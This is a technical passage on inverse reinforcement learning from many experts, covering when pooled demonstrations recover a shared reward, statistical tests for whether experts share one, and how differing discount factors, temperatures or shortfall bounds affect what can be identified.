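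The argument works for any weights, including each expert's own, so the experts need not agree. But the matching policy may not resemble any expert's. Suppose half the drivers take a tunnel because they care only about speed, and the other half take a bridge because they care only about the view. For speed and view, the tunnel scores (1, 0), the bridge (0, 1) and a third road (0.5, 0.5). The drivers' average is (0.5, 0.5), and maximum entropy IRL matches it by giving speed and view equal weight and sending a third of the traffic down each road. Nobody took the third road, and no driver has the fitted weights. If rewards are linear, every driver values this mix of roads exactly as much as the demonstrated one.

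An analyst who wants to preserve the variety among the experts can match more than their average behaviour. Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2023), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning On Aggregated Data*, train a system whose behaviour reproduces the distribution of the experts' summary statistics.

### How many experts, and how far short

A finite sample only approximates the experts' expected feature totals. Suppose that no feature exceeds 1 in size and that w* has length at most 1. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, a matching policy comes within ε of the random expert's reward if the number of experts satisfies

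n ≥ 72 ln(2/δ) d / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

and the trajectories are long enough. Take d = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. The numerator is 72 × 3.69 × 10, or about 2,656, and the denominator is 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025. The bound therefore asks for about 1.06 million experts, with at least 50 steps from each. An error of 0.5 is small here, since total rewards can lie anywhere between about −32 and 32.

Few studies have a million experts, although Noothigattu and colleagues point to an earlier system for ethical dilemmas that used data from 1.3 million people. For the 25 cab drivers in Pittsburgh, with one trip each, the smallest ε that the bound allows is about 103, which is more than the whole range of possible rewards. The proof uses the experts only as a source of independent trajectories, so about 42,500 trips from each of the 25 drivers would work as well as one trip from each of about a million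 experts, if the benchmark is a driver chosen at random from those 25. Rawat and Rust report that Google fitted its route preferences to 110 million trips.

The bound also covers the worst case. In the full version of the paper, Noothigattu and colleagues used 50 trajectories of 30 steps in two simulated grid worlds. The matching policy earned almost exactly the same reward as the random expert.

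How good is the random expert? Let μ* be the feature totals of the best policy under w*, and μᵢ those of expert i. Since w* = wᵢ − ηᵢ, the expert's shortfall is

w*·(μ* − μᵢ) = wᵢ·(μ* − μᵢ) + ηᵢ·(μᵢ − μ*)

The first term on the right cannot be positive, because expert i's policy is the best one for the weights wᵢ. The shortfall is therefore at most the length of ηᵢ times the distance between μᵢ and μ*, and that distance is at most 2√d/(1 − γ). If u is the average squared deviation of a single weight, the expected shortfall is at most

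2d√u / (1 − γ)

Noothigattu and colleagues add terms to the bound for the tails of the noise distribution, but the bound holds without them because the mean of a square root never exceeds the square root of the mean. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, √u equals σ.

With ten features and γ = 0.9, the bound is 200σ. No policy can fall short by more than 63, so the bound is informative only when σ is below 0.32. That is also the typical size of one weight if w* has length 1. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.5, σ must be at most 0.0025. Adding experts does not help, because the average includes their errors too.

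Noothigattu and colleagues show by example that the shortfall can grow in proportion to dσ. In their example, one action earns a reward under w*. The other actions earn no reward, but together they cover every possible combination of the remaining features. Each expert happens to slightly like about half of these features, and some action offers exactly that half. Together, these slight preferences often outweigh the one feature that w* rewards.

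Results are better on typical problems. In a sailing grid world with ten random features per square, the random expert's reward was 14.27 at σ = 0.5 and 9.84 at σ = 1. In the other grid world, where the agent fetches milk past crying and sleeping babies, the rewards at the same noise levels were 3.93 and 0.39. The common weights in both tasks were at most 1 in size, so a σ of 1 is a lot of noise. With ten times that noise, the random expert in the sailing task did about as well as random movement.

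### Three actions, each chosen by a third

Noothigattu and colleagues then ask whether some cleverer algorithm could beat the random expert, and argue that in the worst case none can. Their example has one state and three actions, so that a policy is just a choice of action. The actions have the features

a: (0.5, 0.5), b: (1, −k/2), c: (−k/2, 1)

for some k above zero, and the common weights are (v, v) with v positive. Action a then earns v and the others earn v(1 − k/2), so a is best. But an expert chooses a only if both of their own weights are positive and neither is more than 1 + k times the other. Experts who lean further towards one feature choose b or c.

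Suppose v is set so that both weights are positive for half of the experts. As k rises from zero, the share of experts who choose a rises smoothly from zero towards one half, so at some k it is exactly one third. Actions b and c are symmetric, so one third of the experts then choose each of them. For Gaussian noise with σ = 1, this happens at k ≈ 2.3, where a random expert gets, on average, only about a quarter of the reward for a.

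Noothigattu and colleagues hide the best action by using six features in three pairs. Action a is best if only the first pair matters, b if only the second does, and c if only the third does. They argue that the experts split evenly among the three actions in each case. An algorithm given this split must use the same probabilities in all three cases, so it chooses at least one action with probability no more than a third. If that action is the best one, the algorithm does no better than a random expert, even with infinitely many experts to learn from.

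The step from two features to six has a gap, because the even split requires the four irrelevant weights to be exactly zero for every expert, but the stated assumptions add noise to all six weights. Each feature assigns the values 0.5, 1 and −k/2 to the three actions, and the six features cover all six orderings of these values. The noise therefore favours no action, and the best action keeps its advantage under the common weights. With the Gaussian numbers above, about 40% of the experts choose the best action and about 30% choose each of the others, so picking the most common action would give the right answer.

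For Gaussian noise that is independent and equally large on every weight, no other example can repair the theorem. Let G(w) be the average reward that experts earn, each measured by their own weights, when the common vector is w. G is convex, and its gradient is the average feature vector of the chosen actions, so G has the same gradient at any two common vectors that produce the same choice frequencies. Gaussian noise makes G strictly convex in every direction that changes how the actions compare, so two such vectors must rank the actions identically. The same holds with several states if each policy counts as an action. The impossibility does hold for an analyst who doesn't know which features the experts disagree about, since the three cases can then produce identical data.

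### Doing better than the average expert

If the best action is identifiable, an analyst can find it with an algorithm that Noothigattu and colleagues give for problems with one state and Gaussian noise. For any candidate w, the noise model gives the share of experts expected to choose each action. The algorithm looks for the w that makes the observed choices most probable. This is a convex problem that gradient descent can solve, provided that the feature differences between each action and the others are linearly independent. For that, the number of features must be at least the number of actions minus one.

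They tested the algorithm on the two-feature version of the example, with every feature doubled and common weights of (1, 1), and compared it with picking the most common choice. Each result is an average over 1,000 runs, each with 500 simulated experts. With σ = 1, the most common choice was wrong when k was below about 1 and right when it was higher. The algorithm found the best action in every run from a much smaller k onwards, and failed only when k was so close to zero that almost no expert chose that action. With k held at 1, the most common choice became wrong when σ rose to about 1, while the algorithm remained reliable well beyond that.

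At k = 0.5, for example, the noise model implies that 22% of experts choose a and 39% choose each of the other two. The algorithm can still recommend a, because roughly equal numbers of experts err in opposite directions and the common weights must lie between them. Here pooling does better than copying any one expert could, but the result depends on the noise having the assumed shape.

### When the deviations are not independent

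Much of the theory holds without independence. The matching theorem applies to any set of experts, and the shortfall bound depends only on how large the deviations are. But the link between the data and w* becomes doubtful.

Suppose first that all the experts deviate in the same direction. If a cab company pays its drivers' tolls, every driver in the sample will mind tolls less than ordinary motorists do. Pooling their demonstrations then estimates w* plus the shared deviation, and adding more drivers from the same company would not separate the two.

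Deviations can also be correlated within one expert. Some people may feel strongly about everything and others about very little, so that their weights rise and fall together. From the frequencies above (22%, 39% and 39%), the algorithm infers positive common weights and recommends a. But if each expert's two deviations have a correlation of 0.9, common weights of zero produce nearly the same frequencies (23%, 39% and 39%), and all three actions are equally good. If the correlation is 0.95, the common weights must be negative to produce the 22%, and a is then the worst of the three actions. An analyst who sees one choice per expert cannot estimate this correlation from the choices.

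The same frequencies could also come from camps with different weights. Let 39% of the experts have the weights (3, −1), another 39% the weights (−1, 3), and the remaining 22% the weights (1, 1). Nobody in this population is making a mistake. The average weights are still (1, 1), so the algorithm still recommends a, but a is now a compromise that 78% of the people would not choose for themselves. Recommending it may be reasonable, but that is a decision about how to treat a divided group, and under the noise model it looks like the correction of errors. Other models of like-minded experts can also hide a camp. In *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), all demonstrators share one optimal and one suboptimal pattern of behaviour and differ only in how much of each they show, so a dissenting camp could appear only as a less skilled one.

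Even the compromise depends on the scale of each camp's rewards, which cannot be inferred from the choices. If the first camp's weights were (30, −10) instead of (3, −1), its members would make the same choices, but b would have the highest average reward. Averaging over camps requires knowing how much each expert cares, and we cannot infer this from an expert who always takes the best action.

More recent work on groups with different rewards treats the combination as a separate step. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes a method that estimates each party's reward from comparisons between options, then combines the parties' values with an explicit welfare function, such as the value to the worst-off party. It calls equal weighting a "modeling and normative choice". Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, drop the common vector that Procaccia had earlier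 assumed and choose a policy with voting rules such as approval voting and the Borda count. These rules need only each person's ranking of the policies, so nobody has to decide how to weigh one camp's preferences against another's.

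## Testing whether the experts share a reward

An analyst can detect some disagreements from the demonstrations. When experts share a reward, their choices must satisfy more equations than there are unknown values, and the analyst can check the surplus equations against the demonstrations. The two disagreeing drivers satisfied all of them, so this check would miss their disagreement. The number of surplus equations and the kinds of disagreement that violate them depend on how much the experts' environments differ.

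### Counting the checks

Setting the two formulas for the reward equal gave |S| × |A| equations in 2|S| unknown values. Let ρ be the rank of the matrix that Rolland and colleagues built from them. As the unknown values vary, the left side of the system covers a space of only ρ dimensions. The right side consists of the log ratios of the two policies, which have no reason to lie in that space unless the experts share a reward. The shared-reward assumption therefore imposes

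|S| × |A| − ρ

conditions on the policies. Each condition, or check, is a weighted sum of log ratios that must equal zero.

With 18 states and 5 actions there are 90 equations. The rank was 35 in all the random problems of this size that Rolland and colleagues generated, which leaves 90 − 35 = 55 checks. Counting the data directly gives the same number. The two policies contain 2 × 18 × 4 = 144 free numbers, and 89 of these are used to determine the reward's 90 numbers up to an additive constant, which leaves 144 − 89 = 55.

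What does the second expert contribute? The first expert alone leaves |S| dimensions of the reward open and the pair leaves 2|S| − ρ, so the second expert settles ρ − |S| of them. Adding the checks gives

(ρ − |S|) + (|S| × |A| − ρ) = |S| × (|A| − 1)

which is how many free numbers the second expert's policy contains. Every dimension of the reward that pooling identifies costs one check. The table shows the exchange for 18 states and 5 actions.

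| Second expert's environment | Rank | Dimensions of the reward gained | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the first | 18 | 0 | 72 |
| Partly different | 27 | 9 | 63 |
| Different enough to identify the reward up to a constant | 35 | 17 | 55 |

When two experts act in identical environments with the same discount factor, any difference between their policies is visible as a disagreement, but the second expert reveals nothing new about the reward.

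At the other extreme, a shared reward can explain both experts exactly even when their rewards differ, provided the difference is a shaping term from one environment plus a shaping term from the other. These sums span ρ dimensions. When pooling identifies the reward up to a constant, ρ = 2|S| − 1, so disagreements along 35 of the 90 dimensions in this case can't be detected. Eighteen of these don't affect what the second expert does in their own environment. The other 17 do, but the pooled reward still fits the resulting behavior. They correspond to the 17 dimensions that pooling gained.

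Pairs of environments that reveal little about the reward are better for testing whether experts share it. In Rolland and colleagues' investment model, with 400 states and 20 actions, the rank was 552, but identifying the reward required 799. Testing two firms in those environments would involve 7,448 checks, 247 more than if their behaviour identified the reward.

These counts assume that both experts visit every state. If the second expert never enters 4 of the 18 states, 20 equations are lost, and only 35 checks remain if the rank stays at 35. The counts also assume that the experts sometimes err. If all the experts always take a best action, a constant reward fits them all, so their behaviour cannot contradict the shared-reward assumption unless the analyst rules out constant rewards.

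### What the check in the town can detect

The town's single check, stated in the last section, is easy to derive. With a temperature of 1, a driver's log-odds of staying in each place are

x(A) = r(A,stay) − r(A,move) + γ[V(A) − V(B)]

x(B) = r(B,stay) − r(B,move) + γ[V(B) − V(A)]

When we add the two lines, the terms in γ cancel. The sum x(A) + x(B) is the extra reward for staying rather than moving, totalled over the two places, and it doesn't depend on the driver's discount factor. Two drivers with the same reward must therefore have the same sum.

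The check tests only the preference for staying put. The drivers in the last section disagreed about which place was better, but they would pass the check no matter how many trips the analyst recorded.

One driver stays 73.1% of the time in A and 50% in B, and another stays 59.9% in A and 40.1% in B. The first driver's log-odds are 1 and 0, which sum to 1, and the second's are 0.4 and −0.4, which sum to 0. Because the sums differ, no shared reward fits both drivers. Whether the analyst can detect this depends on the number of visits. The sampling variance of a log-odds estimate is about 1/(nπ(1 − π)), where n is the number of visits and π the probability of staying. With 100 visits to each place by each driver, adding the four variances gives a standard error of 0.42 for the gap of 1, so z = 2.4 and a test at the 5% level rejects the shared reward. With 25 visits, the standard error is 0.83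 and z = 1.2, so chance could easily produce a gap this large.

Those z-values assume that the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities. Real samples vary, so with 100 visits the test would detect this gap only about two-thirds of the time.

If the two drivers who prefer different places had the same discount factor, the analyst could easily detect that their rewards differ. The rank would fall to 2, leaving two checks: under a shared reward, both drivers would have to stay in A at the same rate, and likewise in B. With γ = 0.5 for both, one would stay in A 73.1% of the time and the other 26.9%. With 25 visits to each place, the gap in A alone would be about three standard errors. But the analyst would learn no more about the reward from both drivers than from one.

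A third driver with a third discount factor makes further tests possible. Two drivers already identify the reward, so both free numbers in the third driver's policy become checks, for a total of three. One new check is whether the third driver has the same sum of log-odds as the others. The other compares the driver's preference for A with the forecast from the pooled reward. For the disagreeing pair, the forecast was that a driver with γ = 0.9 would stay in A 94.6% of the time, but the true figure is 85.8% if the third driver has the patient driver's reward. In a mirror-image town with 100 visits to each place by each driver, this gap is about 2.3 standard errors.

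### Likelihood ratios and surplus equations

In larger problems, analysts need a statistic that combines all the checks. The likelihood-ratio test compares two fits. In the separate fit, each expert has their own reward, and if the analyst places no restrictions on these rewards, the fit reproduces every observed choice frequency. In the pooled fit, one reward has to account for all the demonstrations. The statistic is

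2 × (log-likelihood of the separate fit − log-likelihood of the pooled fit)

If the experts share a reward and there are many demonstrations, the test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are checks.

For the drivers whose sums differ by 1, the pooled fit shifts each of the four staying rates by about 6 percentage points. One driver's rates fall to 67% and 44%, and the other's rise to 66% and 46%. The statistic is 5.8 with 100 visits per place, above the 5% threshold of 3.84 for one check, but about 1.4 with 25 visits.

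Econometricians often work with the surplus equations directly. Hansen (1982), in *Large Sample Properties of Generalized Method of Moments Estimators*, considered models with q unknown parameters and r conditions, each of which averages zero at the true parameters. Estimation sets q combinations of the sample averages to zero, at least in large samples. If the model is right, the remaining r − q combinations should also be close to zero. A test of over-identifying restrictions measures how far from zero they are, allowing for sampling error. In large samples, its statistic also follows a chi-squared distribution with r − q degrees of freedom. When r equals q, no combinations remain to test, as Estima points out in the documentation for its econometrics package RATS.

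The same reasoning applies to the two-expert system, where r is |S| × |A| and the data determine ρ combinations of the values. In the town the statistic is z², or 5.7 with 100 visits, which is close to the likelihood ratio. The two tests differ more when data are scarce. The surplus equations contain logarithms of choice frequencies, which are infinite for any action that an expert never took in some state. The likelihood ratio remains finite, but its chi-squared approximation becomes poor. In that case the analyst can simulate demonstrations from the pooled fit, refit both models to each simulated data set, and count how often the likelihood ratio exceeds the observed one.

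Hansen's theory also requires stationary and ergodic observations, which roughly means that the process doesn't drift and that one long record is representative of it. Records that begin in a driver's first week in a new city could violate this.

Adding checks can make a disagreement harder to detect. With 55 checks, the 5% threshold rises to 73.3. A disagreement as strong as the one in the town, with 100 visits, would then lead to a rejection only about one time in seven, because of the sampling noise in the other 54 checks. An analyst who suspects a particular disagreement, such as a different attitude to motorways, should test that one alone, and choose it before looking at the data.

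Otsu, Pesendorfer and Takahashi (2016), in *Pooling data across markets in dynamic Markov games*, faced this loss of power with data on firms in many separate markets. Their most direct test compares choice probabilities estimated from all markets together with those estimated from each market separately, but it tends to have low power when there are many states or actions. They therefore also compare the steady-state distribution, the long-run share of time spent in each state. This comparison involves far fewer numbers, and in their simulations it had high power even with few markets and short records.

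The steady-state test misses some differences between policies. If one driver stays put 60% of the time in each place and another stays put 90% of the time, both spend half their time in A in the long run. The test also requires that every state be reachable from every other. For short records, Otsu and colleagues offer a third test, which starts from each market's first observed state and compares the states visited afterwards with those expected under a common process.

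These tests cover single decision-makers as a special case, and the analyst can apply them to drivers within one city. They are unsuitable for comparing the two cities, because drivers with the same reward should behave differently when the roads differ. Unequal choice probabilities would therefore not be evidence against a shared reward.

### Restricting the reward adds checks

Economists call the soft-optimal model dynamic discrete choice, and one person's choices cannot contradict it. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, fixed the discount factor, the distribution of the random shocks and the utility of one reference action. They proved that, for any choice data, exactly one set of utilities for the other actions then fits. The model can therefore be tested only under further restrictions, such as requiring the experts to share a reward or limiting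 what the reward may depend on.

If the reward depends only on the state, then with 18 states it has 17 numbers that matter. A single expert's policy has 72, so there are 55 checks on even one expert's policy, provided the actions lead to different enough places to identify those 17 numbers. There are also 55 checks for two experts with an unrestricted reward, and 127 for two experts with a shared state-only reward.

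Under this restriction, the two drivers in the town who passed the test before fail it. With p = 0, no single q fits both drivers. Fitting them separately gives q = −2 and q = 2, and with 100 visits to each place, the difference of 4 is about five standard errors.

The same reasoning applies when the reward is built from features. Suppose the reward for the 18-state problem is a weighted sum of ten features that can add up to a constant. Nine directions in the weights then affect behaviour, and we assume each expert's choices reveal all nine. Each expert supplies 72 numbers to explain, so two experts with shared weights give 144 − 9 = 135 checks. Only 9 of these test whether the weights are shared. The other 126 test the features, because nine numbers must explain each expert's 72 even if the experts have different weights.

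The analyst first tests whether the features can describe each expert by comparing an unrestricted fit with one that gives each expert separate feature weights. The analyst then tests whether the experts share a reward by comparing the separate weights with shared ones. If the separate weights fail the first test, the features cannot describe at least one expert, and the second test means little until the analyst finds better features.

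The second comparison is the useful one for the two cities, which have no streets in common. Suppose choices in the first city reveal seven directions in the weights, choices in the second reveal six, and the two together reveal ten. Separate fits estimate 13 numbers and the pooled fit estimates 10, which leaves three checks on whether drivers in the two cities have the same weights. These checks cover only the directions that both cities reveal. If the first city has toll roads and the second has none, pooling supplies a toll weight for the second city, but the data cannot show whether its drivers dislike tolls more than drivers in the first. When each city alone reveals all the weights, the analyst can test every one of them, and pooling only makes the estimates more precise.

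### Exclusion restrictions

Economists also use restrictions that fix much less of the reward. Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, study situations in which something changes a person's prospects without changing their current reward. One of their examples is Rossi's study of petrol buyers who collect loyalty points. A tank of petrol is presumably worth the same to a buyer however many points they have, but each purchase brings the prize closer. Rossi found that purchases became more frequent as points accumulated, which is evidence that buyers look ahead.

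Formally, an exclusion restriction sets two entries of the reward equal, for example the rewards for action a in states s₁ and s₂. Let K be a reference action whose reward is set to zero in every state. Subtracting the log-odds of a against K in the second state from those in the first removes the equal rewards and leaves

log[π(a|s₁)/π(K|s₁)] − log[π(a|s₂)/π(K|s₂)] = γ Σ Δ(s') V(s')

Here Δ(s') is the difference between the two states in how much choosing a instead of K raises the probability of reaching s'. The discount factor and the choice frequencies determine the values through V = (I − γT_K)⁻¹m, where m(s) = −log π(K|s) and T_K is the transition matrix for K. The discount factor is then the only unknown.

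Abbring and Daljord show that the equation may have several solutions, but only finitely many below any fixed limit less than 1. In one of their examples, which has three states, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both solve the equation. If no discount factor from 0 up to 1 solves it, the data contradict the model together with the restriction.

Suppose the cab driver from the first section earns nothing by moving from either place and earns the same by staying in the centre as in the suburb. The two places are then equivalent, so a driver with any discount factor should stay equally often in each. But this driver stays 80% of the time in the centre and 50% in the suburb. One driver's record can therefore contradict the model with just one exclusion restriction (staying earns the same in both places) and a choice of reference reward (moving earns nothing).

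The shared-reward assumption is also a set of exclusion restrictions. If we treat the expert's identity as part of the state, the assumption requires the reward for each state-action pair to be equal for the two experts, which gives |S| × |A| restrictions. The change of city has the same role as the loyalty points, because it changes where a road leads but not the reward for using that kind of road.

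Magnac and Thesmar had used a different restriction, on what they call the current value of an action. This is the difference in value between taking the action now and the reference action next, and taking the reference action both times, with free choice afterwards in both cases. If two states have the same current value but differ in their prospects, the equation for the discount factor is linear and has at most one solution. Further restrictions of this kind can be tested. Abbring and Daljord object that the current value mixes present and future rewards, so it is hard to think of a natural event that would leave it unchanged.

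The test result can depend on small differences in the data. When Abbring and Daljord lowered one choice probability in the three-state example from 49% to 48%, the number of discount factors that fitted fell from two to zero. Estimating a probability near one half with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 10,000 visits.

Sampling noise also matters when there are several restrictions. In another example, the true discount factor, 0.90, was the only one that satisfied both restrictions. After the researchers added noise too small to change the choice probabilities at two decimal places, no discount factor satisfied both, even though the model was still correct. The researchers therefore accept every discount factor that comes close enough to satisfying both restrictions, which in this case gave the ranges 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.79 to 0.91.

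Each discount factor the analyst has to estimate can use up a check that would otherwise help test whether the experts share a reward. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) studies people who give extra weight to the present and so have two discount factors, and finds that at least two exclusion restrictions are needed to identify them. A shared reward may still be testable, because a discount factor has to lie between 0 and 1. If the town's drivers share a state-only reward with q = 2, the impatient driver's log-odds of −0.4 would require a discount factor of −0.2, which is impossible. Log-odds of 0.2 would require a discount factor of 0.1, which is possible, so the analyst would have no reason to reject the shared reward.

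### Which assumption failed?

A rejection means that at least one assumption is false, and the shared reward is only one of them. According to Magnac and Thesmar, the standard model assumes that random shocks are added to the reward, that people know the true probabilities of what follows each choice, and that the shocks are independent from one period to the next. Independence rules out lasting differences between people that the analyst does not observe. A driver who wrongly expects a bridge to be congested can cause a rejection even if all the drivers want the same thing. Differences in skill or planning horizon can have the same effect.

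Otsu and colleagues had this difficulty with real data. They tested whether records from different regional markets in the American cement industry could come from one process, and rejected that hypothesis. The firms might have settled into different patterns of competition, the rules of competition might have differed, or the model might have omitted something about the markets. The researchers say these explanations are difficult to tell apart. The first explanation does not apply to drivers who make their decisions alone.

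Restricting the reward makes the test more powerful but creates the same ambiguity. Suppose both drivers in the town have the reward p = 0.5 and q = 0. An analyst who wrongly assumes p = 0 infers q = 2 from the impatient driver, as before, but q = 0.5 from the patient one. With 400 visits to each place, that gap is nearly four standard errors, so the test wrongly rejects a shared reward. Dropping the assumption that p = 0 removes the false rejection, but the analyst can then no longer detect the drivers who prefer opposite places.

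## Telling different rewards from different skill or planning horizon

Drivers who have the same reward can still fail a test for a shared reward if they differ in skill or planning horizon. The soft-optimal model represents skill by the temperature and planning horizon by the discount factor. So far we have mostly assumed that the analyst knows both for every driver, which is rarely true in practice.

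Consider a one-off choice between a tunnel and a bridge. The log-odds of taking the tunnel are

(r(tunnel) − r(bridge)) / λ

One driver takes the tunnel 88.1% of the time (log-odds of 2), and another takes it 73.1% of the time (log-odds of 1). If the first driver has a temperature of λ = 1, the tunnel's reward is 2 higher than the alternative's for that driver. The second driver could have the same temperature and a reward difference of 1, or the same reward difference and a temperature of 2. Under both explanations, the second driver has a 73.1% chance of taking the tunnel each time, so more records of this choice cannot tell them apart.

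Changing the temperature never reverses a preference, so if the second driver usually takes the bridge and the first usually does not, they must differ in some other way. It also scales the log-odds of every one-off choice by the same factor. If the second driver's log-odds are half the first's at the tunnel but equal to them at a toll road, temperature alone cannot explain the difference.

In the two-state town, the discount factor adds a third explanation. With a temperature of λ, the log-odds of staying in A are

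x = ((1 − γ)p + γq) / λ

For drivers who care only about where they are, p is 0 and x is γq/λ, so their choices determine only this combination. Suppose one driver has q = 2, γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and therefore stays in A 73.1% of the time. A second driver stays 62.2% of the time, a log-odds of 0.5. The table gives three explanations for the second driver's choices. Its last two columns show how often this driver would stay in A if the city paid 1 unit of reward either for each period spent in A or for each choice that leads to A.

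| How the second driver differs | q | γ | λ | Stays in A now | Paid for being in A | Paid for choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker preference | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 62.2% | 73.1% | 81.8% |
| Shorter horizon | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 62.2% | 67.9% | 81.8% |
| More random choices | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 62.2% | 67.9% | 73.1% |

The explanations predict the same present behaviour but different responses to a subsidy. Payment for a choice arrives immediately and raises the log-odds of that choice by 1/λ. Payment for being in A arrives one step after the choice, so it raises the log-odds by γ/λ. An analyst who observed the responses to both payments could work out λ and γ, but only by assuming that the payment is worth the same to every driver.

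### Unknown planning horizons

Two intensive care teams may agree about what is good for a patient and still differ in how soon they take the patient off a ventilator. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* to introduce experts who share a reward but have different discount factors, which the analyst does not know. The experts also share dynamics, and their reward depends only on the state they reach.

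Once the analyst guesses the discount factors, the problem is a system of linear equations, as it is when they are known. Yao and colleagues show that a wrong guess can make the equations contradictory, so that no reward fits. A wrong guess can also produce a single solution, unique up to a constant, that reproduces every expert's behaviour but is not the true reward.

The second outcome is easy to produce in the town. The two drivers who shared the reward p = 0, q = 2 had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.5 and log-odds of 0.4 and 1. An analyst who mixes up the discount factors writes

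0.5p + 0.5q = 0.4

0.8p + 0.2q = 1

and finds p = 1.4 and q = −0.6. The true reward does not satisfy these equations, because with γ = 0.5 it implies log-odds of 1 for a driver who shows 0.4. For a new driver with γ = 0.9, the analyst forecasts a staying rate of 40.1%, and the correct figure is 85.8%. Getting the order right helps. Guesses of 0.5 and 0.8 are also wrong, but they lead to a forecast of 76.9%.

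Adding more drivers would not reveal the mistake in this mirror-image town, because each driver adds one equation and one unknown discount factor. In a larger problem, a new expert adds up to |S| × (|A| − 1) informative choice frequencies but only one unknown discount factor. Yao and colleagues tried every combination of discount factors, in steps of 0.01, in three small simulated problems with three experts each. No reward fit any combination except the true one. When they kept only two experts in the smallest problem, exactly one reward fit each pair of different discount factors. About 40% of those rewards did badly in new environments, where policies trained on them lost on average more than half of the attainable value.

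Trying every combination soon becomes too slow, so Yao and colleagues propose two algorithms that search more selectively. Both fix a guess, find the best reward for it, and use Bayesian optimisation to choose the next guess. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick a promising point to try.

One algorithm is for experts who always take the best action. It extends linear-programming IRL, an early method that looks for a reward under which the expert's action beats the next best by the largest margin. Adding up these margins over the experts failed in the smallest problem, because the total was highest with discount factors of 0, 1 and 1. Two experts who behaved differently then had the same horizon, so each had to be indifferent between their own action and the other's. The new algorithm first finds the states and actions where some reward can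 make an expert's choice strictly better, then maximises the smallest margin among them.

The other algorithm, for soft-optimal experts, uses one set of reward weights to match each expert's discounted feature totals. Yao and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood, which looks simpler, can return a reward and discount factors that fail to reproduce the experts' behaviour. The likelihood they consider weights later choices by the discount factors being estimated, so lowering a discount factor can raise the likelihood by making later choices count for less. An analyst can avoid this by giving every recorded choice equal weight, since the true choice probabilities then maximise the expected log-likelihood.

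Both algorithms recovered the order of the discount factors in all three problems, but not their values. In the smallest problem, the soft-optimal experts had discount factors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95, and the estimates were 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98. The soft-optimal algorithm never underestimated a discount factor, probably because it considers all guesses that approximately match the feature totals and picks the one with the most discounted entropy, which increases with the discount factor. In 100 new environments per problem, the learned rewards led to an average loss of at most 4% of the attainable value, except in the smallest problem, where the soft-optimal algorithm lost 21%.

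All the experts in these experiments shared a reward. If they had not, the free discount factors could have hidden part of the disagreement, as in the table above.

### Bounding each expert's shortfall

Temperature describes only random mistakes, but a driver who has never heard of the tunnel makes the same mistake every day. Instead of modelling mistakes, Kim and colleagues have the analyst state, for each expert k, a number εₖ that limits how far the expert's average reward may fall below the best attainable. A reward is feasible for an expert if it respects that limit, and the method keeps only the rewards that are feasible for every expert.

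All the experts act in one environment with the same discount factor. Let dₖ(s,a) be the share of (discounted) time that expert k spends on each state-action pair, and μ(s) the probability of starting in s. A reward r is in the intersection if some function v satisfies

v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s') ≥ r(s,a) for every s and a

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) − Σ r(s,a) dₖ(s,a) ≤ εₖ for every expert k

The first line requires v to be at least the optimal value in every state. The first sum in the second line is therefore at least the best attainable average reward, with equality when v is the optimal value function. The second sum is the reward the expert obtains. All the constraints are linear in r and v, so standard linear programming can search the set.

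Adding an expert can only remove rewards from the set. Kim and colleagues show that the set shrinks exactly when it contains a reward under which the new expert falls short by more than the stated bound. The coverage condition from the first section guarantees that such a reward exists.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* uses similar bounds but requires one expert who is known to be optimal. That expert's behaviour shows which actions are best, and the others limit how much worse the remaining actions can be, though an expert who copies the optimal one adds nothing. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9. With only the optimal expert, an action that expert avoids could be worse than the best action by as much as 10 in total discounted reward. If another expert always takes that action in that state, and falls short of the optimal total by at most 0.5, the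 action can be worse by at most 0.5. If the other expert takes it only 10% of the time, it could be worse by as much as 5.

Kim and colleagues do not require an optimal expert. They ask how closely the set of rewards that satisfy every expert's constraint determines optimal behaviour. The policy that is optimal under the true reward may be suboptimal under other rewards in this set. Let G be its largest shortfall from optimal under any of them. When G is zero, the policy is optimal for every reward in the set. They give two bounds on G, both of which assume that no expert's constraint excludes the true reward.

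One upper bound on G is useful when the experts' combined behavior is nearly optimal. For any weighting of the experts, G is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the total absolute difference, over all states and actions, between the weighted average of the experts' time shares and the optimal policy's shares. The second is the average of the εₖ with the same weights. If the first term is 0.1 and the second is 0.02, G is at most 0.12.

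The other bound allows every expert to be poor, provided that they are poor in different ways. Write d* for the optimal policy's time shares, and let r̃ be a reward under which that policy falls short by more than δ. We want some expert to rule r̃ out. Suppose there is a reward r', under which d* is optimal, and an expert k with two properties. Under r', expert k falls short by at least εₖ − δ, so the stated bound has little slack. And moving from r' to r̃ raises the optimal policy's earnings by more than it raises expert k's. Then

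shortfall of k under r̃ = shortfall of d* under r̃ + r̃·(d* − dₖ) > δ + r'·(d* − dₖ) ≥ εₖ

and expert k's constraint excludes r̃. If this works for every such r̃, G is at most δ. The guarantee therefore depends on stating each expert's shortfall almost exactly. A generous bound is safer, because it is less likely to exclude the true reward, but it also leaves slack that lets false rewards stay.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. Experts who did not know a portal walked past it. In one test, each new expert knew one more portal than the last, up to all 20. In another, each expert knew one portal that no other expert knew. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps. The comparison method is maximum entropy IRL with the same fixed temperature for every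 expert.

| Experts | Method | Shortfall with 1 expert | Shortfall with 20 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | Feasible sets | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
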